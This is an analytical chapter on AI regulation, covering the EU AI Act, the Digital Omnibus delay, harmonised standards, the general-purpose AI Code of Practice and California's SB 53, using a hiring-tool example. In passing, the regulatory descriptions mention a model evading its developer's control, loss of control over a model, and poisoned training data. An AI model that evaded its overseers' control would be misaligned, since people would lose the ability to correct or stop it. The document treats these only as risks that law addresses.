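A contract protects the employer that negotiated it, but a statute can impose the same duties on every vendor in the market. In June 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, and in July 2026 it amended the Act through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the old and new wording together in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

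The Act places most of its duties on the *provider*, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work. For the hiring tool, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A vendor in California also has duties if an employer in Denmark uses its scores.

### Four levels of risk

An official overview, the European Commission's *AI Act*, divides AI systems into four levels of risk:

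| Level | Legal consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Prohibition | Social scoring |
| High | Requirements before sale and duties during use | CV-sorting software |
| Limited | Duty to disclose that AI is involved | Chatbots |
| Minimal | No specific duties | Spam filters |

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside check under EU product law, or its use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring.

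A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Predicting how well applicants would do a job is profiling, so the hiring tool is high-risk even if its scores only prepare a recruiter's decision. A program that only turned scanned CVs into text would probably be exempt.

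Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, though they must document their reasoning and register the system. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warned in 2025 that the exemption could become a loophole unless authorities apply it narrowly and monitor how providers use it.

### The nine prohibited practices

The Commission counts nine prohibited practices, most of them with conditions or exceptions:

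1. Manipulating or deceiving people into decisions that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.
2. Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation with the same result.
3. Scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting.
4. Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.
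5. Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.
6. Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
7. Using biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation.
8. Using live facial recognition for policing in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing persons.
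9. Generating intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The EU's ban on social scoring is narrower than the one in UNESCO's Recommendation, but it is binding. The Commission's guidelines apply the ban on inferring emotions to recruitment, so a vendor can't add a feature that scores applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in video interviews.

The last prohibition, known as the "nudification" ban, shows how much detail a workable ban needs. A provider breaks it by marketing a system intended to produce such images. A provider also breaks it by marketing a system without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the images without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of producing them, so an accidental image doesn't count. According to the preamble to the European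 Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, though a court may have to decide what "sufficiently" means.

### What became of the seven requirements

The Commission's expert group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. Most of them reappear in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, some only in part.

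| 2019 requirement | Place in the Act | What became more precise | What stayed vague or dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14; Article 26 for deployers | Overseers must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Most of "agency", the informed choices of the people affected |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15 | Instructions must declare accuracy; defences must cover named attacks, such as poisoned training data | Accuracy need only be "appropriate" |
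| Privacy and data governance | Article 10; data protection law covers privacy | Providers must examine the data's origin, preparation and gaps | Data must be "sufficiently representative", with no figure |
| Transparency | Article 13; disclosure duties in Articles 26 and 50 | A list of what the instructions must contain | Article 13 informs the deployer, not the person scored |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Parts of Articles 10 and 16 | Providers must look for bias in data, reduce it and make systems accessible to disabled people | No measure of fairness, no threshold and no duty to consult those affected |
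| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes under Article 95 | Reports of serious environmental harm; records of general-purpose models' energy use | Nearly everything else |
| Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17 | Technical files, logs and written responsibilities for managers and staff | Redress, which the Act mostly leaves to other law |

Article 9, on risk management, applies across the whole list and comes closest to a testable requirement. Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. But the provider chooses these itself, and it also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The vendor in the earlier example could choose equal error rates as its metric and pass, despite the tool's unequal selection rates. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail.

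The article on human oversight specifies what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't require anyone to show that they succeed. One of its aims is that they "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, a warning about discrimination didn't stop professionals from relying on the biased AI.

Societal well-being lost the most. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes on matters such as environmental sustainability, which returns the subject to soft law. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information, so it probably leaves out much of the harm that arises when every local employer uses the same hiring tool.

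### What the hiring tool's vendor and employer must do

Under the amended Act, the vendor's main duties from 2 December 2027 are to:

- identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and keep the assessment up to date;
- examine the training data for bias and gaps;
- design the tool so that a recruiter can interpret, disregard or reverse its scores;
- give employers instructions that state its accuracy, its known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups;
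- build in automatic logs, and keep any that it controls for at least six months;
- run a quality management system and keep the technical file for ten years;
- complete a conformity assessment before sale, add the CE mark that signals compliance, and register the tool;
- correct, withdraw or recall the tool if it doesn't comply.

The employer must:

- follow the instructions and monitor how the tool performs;
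- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any data it controls and feeds into the tool is relevant and representative;
- suspend the tool and alert the vendor and the authorities if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the tool at the workplace;
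- tell applicants that they are subject to the tool.

The duty to tell applicants that software is scoring them is the one a rejected applicant would notice. Without it, she may never find out. The six-month minimum for keeping logs helps her less, because she may not suspect discrimination until after that period.

An employer can also become a provider. Suppose it sets up a general chatbot, not already classified as high-risk, to rank CVs. Changing the chatbot's intended purpose in this way makes it high-risk, so the employer takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if the employer puts its own name on a high-risk tool or substantially modifies one. A small company could easily do this without realising that it now needs a risk management process and a technical file.

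### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Whether a tool violates someone's rights often depends on where and how people use it, which the provider may not know. Article 27 therefore requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe:

- the process in which they will use it;
- how long and how often they will use it;
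- who is likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to those people;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that buys the hiring tool must carry out an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same tool normally doesn't have to, even if it receives far more applications.

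Deployers will have to record their answers for the fundamental rights impact assessment in an official template. The European Commission announced a draft of the template on 16 November 2026 and set a comment deadline of 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The duty to carry out the assessment starts on 2 December 2027.

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, objects that deployers assess themselves, with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the form. The criticism is fair, because deployers must notify the authority of the results but don't need its approval, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which they must abandon the system. The preamble suggests that deployers consult affected groups but doesn't require it. Still, a council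 that has recorded a risk of discrimination can't later claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

The quality of an assessment also depends on how it combines different risks. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a method for EU-funded researchers that grades likelihood and severity separately for each right, on four levels. It uses no numerical scores and doesn't average across rights. With averaging, a hiring tool's strong privacy protection could offset a serious risk of discrimination, even though it wouldn't help an applicant who was discriminated against.

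### Separate duties for general-purpose models

The four risk levels depend largely on what a system is for, which works badly for a model that can draft letters, write software and rank CVs. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

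Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. A code of practice gives more detail.

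If the hiring tool runs on such a model, its vendor can expect information from the model's developer but must still meet every high-risk duty itself. Outsiders have limited ability to check what the developer says. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports on a November 2026 open letter arguing that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

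### The calendar after the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the 2025 dates, and the Omnibus changed several of the later ones.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
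| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including disclosure duties for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | The "nudification" ban; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

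The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for hiring tools by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. Some tools will be exempt for longer. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy before the new date, it can keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Employers using that model are also exempt from the deployer's duties. Most vendors update their software often, which limits the exemption, but the exemption still gives them a reason to launch before December 2027 and to describe later changes as minor.

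### For and against the delay

The case for delay is that companies couldn't reasonably comply with rules whose details didn't exist yet. The European Parliament and Council cite late technical standards and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities. Without the delay, a vendor in August 2026 would have had to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy without a standard to follow and, in some countries, without an authority to ask. Small companies often can't hire lawyers to make an educated guess, as large ones can.

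*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It also reports that civil society groups and trade unions warned against reopening the Act at all, and that the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and several other changes. The Commission prepared no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The change means that rejected applicants must wait another 16 months for a right under the Act to know that software scored them. Companies that prepared for the original date gain nothing from having done so.

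The opponents won some changes. The Commission had proposed dropping registration for systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, but the final law keeps a simpler form of registration. The Commission had also wanted governments to promote AI training instead of requiring companies to train their staff. Under the final law, companies must still support training but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The high-risk duties now apply from fixed dates, whereas the proposal tied them to the availability of standards, subject to a final deadline.

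The lack of technical standards is a convincing reason to delay the duties on accuracy, robustness and risk management, but a weak reason to delay some of the deployer's duties, which the Omnibus also postponed. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses the tool, or to give a named recruiter the authority to overturn a score. Supporters of the delay could answer that a single starting date is simpler, and that deployers depend on the provider's instructions. Deployers do need those instructions for monitoring, but that hardly justifies delaying a short notice to applicants.

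### Whether product safety law can protect rights

The EU modelled much of the Act on its laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, a manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements, documents the result, adds the CE mark and sells it throughout the Union. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that such standards focus on technical measures and can never be enough, because most risks to safety, rights and the environment depend on the social system around the technology.

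The hiring tool shows the difficulty of protecting rights through product law. Whether its selection ratio is unlawful depends on each employer's circumstances, which the vendor may not know when it sells the tool, whereas a lift cable's ability to bear its rated load doesn't depend on who is riding in the lift. Product law also accepts some remaining risk if the product is safe enough overall, but a right belongs to an individual, so an applicant who suffers discrimination has a claim even if the tool treats nearly everyone else well. The people the tool scores also have no formal part in the vendor's assessment.

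One reply is that the Act puts rights at its centre. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on the draft Act, notes that the effect on fundamental rights helps determine a system's risk level and whether the Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list. This explains why hiring software is on the list. But the effect on rights only settles which systems the rules cover, while the criticism concerns the rules themselves.

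Marion Ho-Dac, a legal scholar at Artois University, offers a stronger reply. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act and the Challenge of Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2026), she argues that the Act may create a new "human rights risk-based approach", which combines product safety with methods from human rights law. The standards now in preparation give her some support. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that the draft standard on risk management covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. But saying when a risk to a right is unacceptable is harder than listing rights in a standard.

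The best reply is that the Act doesn't have to protect rights alone. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but they are weak in disputes over software, mainly because the injured person lacks evidence. Product law is good at producing logs, technical files and declared accuracy figures, which courts and equality bodies could use as evidence. How well this will work is uncertain. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) asks whether all the rights in the EU's Charter will get equal protection, how product regulators will work with the bodies that protect rights, and how much weight the rights impact assessments will carry.

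The criticism is therefore right that a CE mark can't show that a hiring tool treats people fairly. It is weaker as an argument against having the product rules, because rights law can draw on them. The gap is widest for private employers, who know the context that the vendor lacks, but most of whom don't have to carry out the rights assessment meant to take it into account.

### Too heavy and too early

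Other critics think the Act is too demanding. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argues in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that accumulated regulation raises costs and keeps companies out of markets. Much of the cost of a technical file or quality management system doesn't depend on how many customers a vendor has, so a start-up pays proportionately more than a large competitor. The Commission originally estimated the maximum burden at €10,000 per company, but Niestadt notes that it has since said several of its cost estimates could be too low.

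On this view, legislators also fixed detailed duties before anyone knew which of them would work. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and had to propose amendments to the high-risk rules before those rules began to apply. Discrimination law already forbids the harm that matters most in hiring, and it applies to results, whatever technology the employer uses.

Critics can add that the alternative to a hiring tool is usually a recruiter, who keeps no automatic logs and isn't tested for bias beforehand. If the Act makes tools expensive, some employers will go back to unaided recruiters, and applicants may be worse off. In Kaya and Bogers' Danish data, the gap between men's and women's contact rates was smaller when recruiters checked the AI's list before searching than when they skipped it.

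The same data also supports the other side, because contacting only the AI's top recommendations would have widened the gap. A law that discourages AI tools could therefore help or harm applicants, depending on the tool and how recruiters use it, and an employer can't tell which without the kind of testing the Act requires. Discrimination law can't easily replace this testing, since it usually applies after the harm and relies on applicants to discover it. Some scholars cited by Niestadt argue that clear rules can encourage adoption, because companies invest more confidently when they know what the law requires.

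The cost argument is harder to settle. The Commission's highest estimate of the administrative savings from the delay is €204 million, which is small for an economy the size of the EU's. The estimate leaves out products that small companies never launch, and nobody has a reliable figure for those.

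## Standards and codes that spell out the legal duty

The AI Act's cost to a vendor depends partly on how demanding its vaguer phrases turn out to be. Article 15, for example, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The hiring tool in the earlier example sorted 800 of 1,000 applicants correctly, so its vendor could declare an accuracy of 80%. An employer who cares mainly about the shortlist might put it at 74%, because only 336 of the 452 people the tool accepted were qualified. A tool that rejected everyone would score 58% on the vendor's measure, and the same tool would score 95% for a job that only one applicant in twenty could do.

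The legislators left open which measure to use, how high a score is appropriate, and whether to judge it against an unaided recruiter, rival tools or the best tool anyone could build. In EU product law, the answers usually come from *harmonised standards*, technical documents that private bodies write at the European Commission's request.

### How a standard acquires legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

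The Commission first sends a request to one or more of the recognised European standards bodies. For AI, it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021, and its working groups draft the text. The national bodies appoint the experts who take part. Seven Commission officials observe the work and may advise on the law, but they don't draft or vote. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and normally to a formal vote of the national bodies.

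The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and against its own request. Among other things, it checks whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The standard has no legal effect until then. A provider that follows the cited standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities start by assuming that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

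Harmonised standards are voluntary. A vendor can comply with the Act in another way, but it must then show that its system's accuracy is "appropriate". The presumption of conformity applies only to the Act, so an employer sued for discrimination can't defend itself by showing that the vendor followed an AI standard.

### One standard finished

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a European Parliament briefing. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut that the two bodies announced in October 2025. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with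 any comments in the next version.

The ETUC reported that the draft standard on quality management failed to get the required level of approval in an enquiry that closed in January 2026. CEN and CENELEC nevertheless published it in July as EN 18286, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declared that it "changes everything". It had no legal effect until it was cited in the Official Journal, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates to 14 October. The other standards that the Commission requested were still in development that month.

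| Subject | Document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German enquiry ended on 11 November |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began in May; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry began in May; publication planned for May 2027 |
| Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | In development |
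| Bias and quality of datasets | prEN 18283 and 18284 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project opened in August |

The list of subjects comes mainly from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. The dates come from three catalogue entries, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

The missing standards helped delay the high-risk duties until December 2027, but that date may also be too early. If the logging standard keeps to its schedule, vendors will have six months to apply it, minus the time the Commission takes to review it. The standard on accuracy is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project, only 16 months before the duties apply. The committee may be able to reuse earlier drafts, but EN 18286 came out more than three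 years after the first request.

If the standards don't arrive or aren't good enough, the Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications" itself. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. When the duty begins, a hiring tool's vendor may therefore still have to decide alone what "appropriate" accuracy means.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

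EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, including its governance, its documentation and its control over a system from design to retirement, as the Act's article on quality management requires. But this means that the first presumption of conformity available to providers depends on having a good process, while the standards on accuracy and bias are unfinished.

Companies that wanted a certificate earlier could use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside body can then certify this management system, but the certificate does not cover the product. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.

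The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough to meet the Act's article on quality management, because the two differ fundamentally in their aims and in how they define "risk". The ISO standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which a company usually judges by its own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A lawsuit by rejected applicants is a risk in both senses, but discrimination that nobody discovers harms the applicants and may not affect the vendor. The ISO standard requires companies to assess effects on individuals but lets them decide how much weight to give those effects.

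The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST does not certify anyone against it. The framework divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (set policies and responsibilities), *map* (work out the system's context and whom it could harm), *measure* (test and track the risks) and *manage* (decide what to do about them). NIST expressly declines to prescribe how much risk is tolerable. If two vendors followed the framework faithfully and both found that their tools had a selection ratio of 0.76, one could withdraw its tool while the other kept selling.

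Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, counts ISO/IEC 42001 as soft law without legal penalties, and the same is true of the NIST framework. Legislators can still give such documents some legal weight. A 2025 Texas statute offers a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

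Either document gives an employer modest evidence that the vendor keeps records and has someone in charge, but the employer will still need the test results. An employer shown an ISO certificate should ask which parts of the company it covers and request the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the vendor has adopted and its reasons for leaving out others.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

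General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. Their providers can rely instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has three chapters:

- *Transparency* supplies a form for documenting a model, for the authorities and for companies that build on it.
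- *Copyright* commits providers to a copyright policy, to respecting machine-readable refusals when they collect text and images from the web, and to a contact point for complaints.
- *Safety and security* applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers write a safety framework, report serious incidents and assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

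The Code is far more specific than the Act, but it still leaves central decisions to the companies. Each provider sets the levels of risk it will accept, though it has to justify them. Other commitments need interpretation. The eighth requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission in October 2026, explains how to read that commitment and its two companion measures on resources and risk culture. It offers a legal analysis, comparisons with other safety-critical industries and a detailed checklist.

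Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the full Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission concentrates on whether they keep their commitments, and can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signatories don't get a presumption of conformity, which, as Marcelin notes, only harmonised standards can provide.

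A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that signs, and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the differences, and warns that it may send non-signatories more requests for information. The Code is stronger than the White House commitments because the law behind it binds companies whether or not they sign.

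### From an article to a test

How much a standard settles depends on which choices it makes and which it hands on. Article 10 of the Act requires the hiring tool's vendor to examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. The draft standard on bias is meant to explain how. Its scope, as summarised in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" under their own specification of the system. If the final standard lets that specification determine the test, the vendor's route might look like this:

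| Stage | Value judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Bias matters if it is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination | EU legislators |
| Standard | Companies may help define which bias is unwanted | JTC 21 |
| Specification | Qualified people in both groups should be equally likely to be accepted, within five percentage points | Vendor |
| Test data | "Qualified" means that a manager rated the person highly after a year | Vendor and employer |
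| Pass mark | The gap in the sample must be under five points | Vendor's statistician |

On the earlier figures, the tool accepts 80% of qualified people in both groups, so the gap is zero and it passes.

The vendor's pass mark leaves applicants with the risk that the sample is misleading. With only 300 qualified people in one group and 120 in the other, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 8.5 points either way. A stricter rule that required the vendor to rule out a gap of more than five points would shift that risk to the vendor. The same result would then be a failure, and the vendor would need roughly three times as many qualified applicants in each group to pass.

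The test also does not account for the tool's selection ratio of 0.76, which a judge might later find discriminatory even though everyone in the chain had followed the rules.

CEN and CENELEC have already adopted an international document on treating unwanted bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791. But *Standardised bias?* points out that it is a technical specification, not a standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity.

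### Whether private committees should decide

Choices like these underlie a serious objection to harmonised standards. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the EU was producing them. It argued that the standards are part of EU law and affect fundamental rights, yet a few large companies dominate the drafting and the public can't see who the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings.

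The membership figures are disputed. The group's report, *Bias Baked In* (2025), found that 55% of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. The European Commission replied that in a later questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. An independent expert may also do consultancy work, so the two counts could include some of the same people. Outsiders can't check this, because the committee's membership list doesn't show professional affiliations and the Commission says it holds no official statistics.

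Supporters of the system point out that somebody who has never built a hiring tool will struggle to write a reproducible test for one, and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to include engineers, but it doesn't explain why they should decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, since they have no special knowledge of that. Other interests are also represented on the committee. A small-business organisation convenes the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions' confederation leads the one on inclusiveness. The EU helps to pay for their work, but the unions' annual grant for all standardisation, not just on AI, averages €366,000.

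Speed is a weaker defence. The first AI standard took almost three and a half years from request to citation, while the EU proposed and adopted the Digital Omnibus in under eight months. But writing a full set of technical rules into legislation would take much longer than amending some dates.

The Commission's review is more reassuring. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that standards get a meaningful substantive review before approval. She also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. In February 2025 officials examined all the drafts and objected, among other things, to how detailed the technical requirements were. But the Commission can't rewrite a standard's technical content, and its reviewers have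 to compare the text with an Act that says "appropriate", a word that many different thresholds would fit. The European Parliament and national governments can also formally object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

Courts can also check harmonised standards. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin, that these standards are part of EU law and that it can interpret them. In a 2024 case about toy safety standards, it held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. An applicant should therefore be able to read a cited standard without buying it. She may not be able to see the drafts and minutes, which would show who argued for a threshold. The Commission maintains that they aren't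 law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter that the Court hasn't ruled on them.

None of these checks gives the choice of threshold to someone voters can remove. That matters little for the format of a log file, which a committee of engineers can settle, but a great deal for the size of an acceptable disparity. Legislators could set the permitted disparity themselves and ask the committee only how to measure it. If they don't, the Act still allows the Commission to adopt common specifications where standards insufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights. That would at least give the decision to a public body, although its officials would have the same difficulty as the vendor in choosing a number.

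## Making companies follow their own published rules: California's SB 53

California's legislature let companies choose their own thresholds. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act deals only with catastrophes, so it doesn't help a rejected job applicant, but a legislature could use the same design for almost any duty, including fair hiring.

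### What the Act requires

SB 53 covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

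A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and the risks from models it uses internally;
- follow that framework and review it at least once a year;
- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model;
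- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

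The second duty on the list matters most. SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to skip a test promised in its framework, which broke no law when frameworks were voluntary. But the legislature didn't say how good the framework has to be. In its analysis for a September 2025 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a "very light-touch approach" with no particular standards for what companies disclose. Late amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claimed to do.

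Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists among SB 1047's most controversial provisions a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

### Whistleblowers

Outsiders see only what a developer publishes, so the Act also protects some employees who report problems. A *covered employee* is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act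 on it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than hers, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A private person can therefore enforce at least one part of the Act.

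Late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections, and the committee's analysis confirms that they removed contractors. The word "illusion" in the headline of Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, is too strong, because the Act expressly preserves California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report a violation. But the Act still leaves a gap for contractors, and for an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law. Such dangers are more likely under a statute that lets each company write most of its own rules.

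### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, best explains the reasoning behind this design. AI changes so fast that legislators risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. The companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators can use the findings when they write later laws.

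The Act relies much more on trust than on verification. The state receives documents, incident reports and whistleblowers' disclosures, but SB 53 gives no official a specific right to test a model or inspect a developer's files. The law firm Akerman finds no clear mechanism in California or New York for checking that a developer complies with its own framework. Singer and colleagues accept much of this. They call the Act a first step and want California to expand its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it learns of serious incidents.

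### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied the design. John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. All three laws rely on published frameworks and incident reports, but differ in who checks them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
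|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

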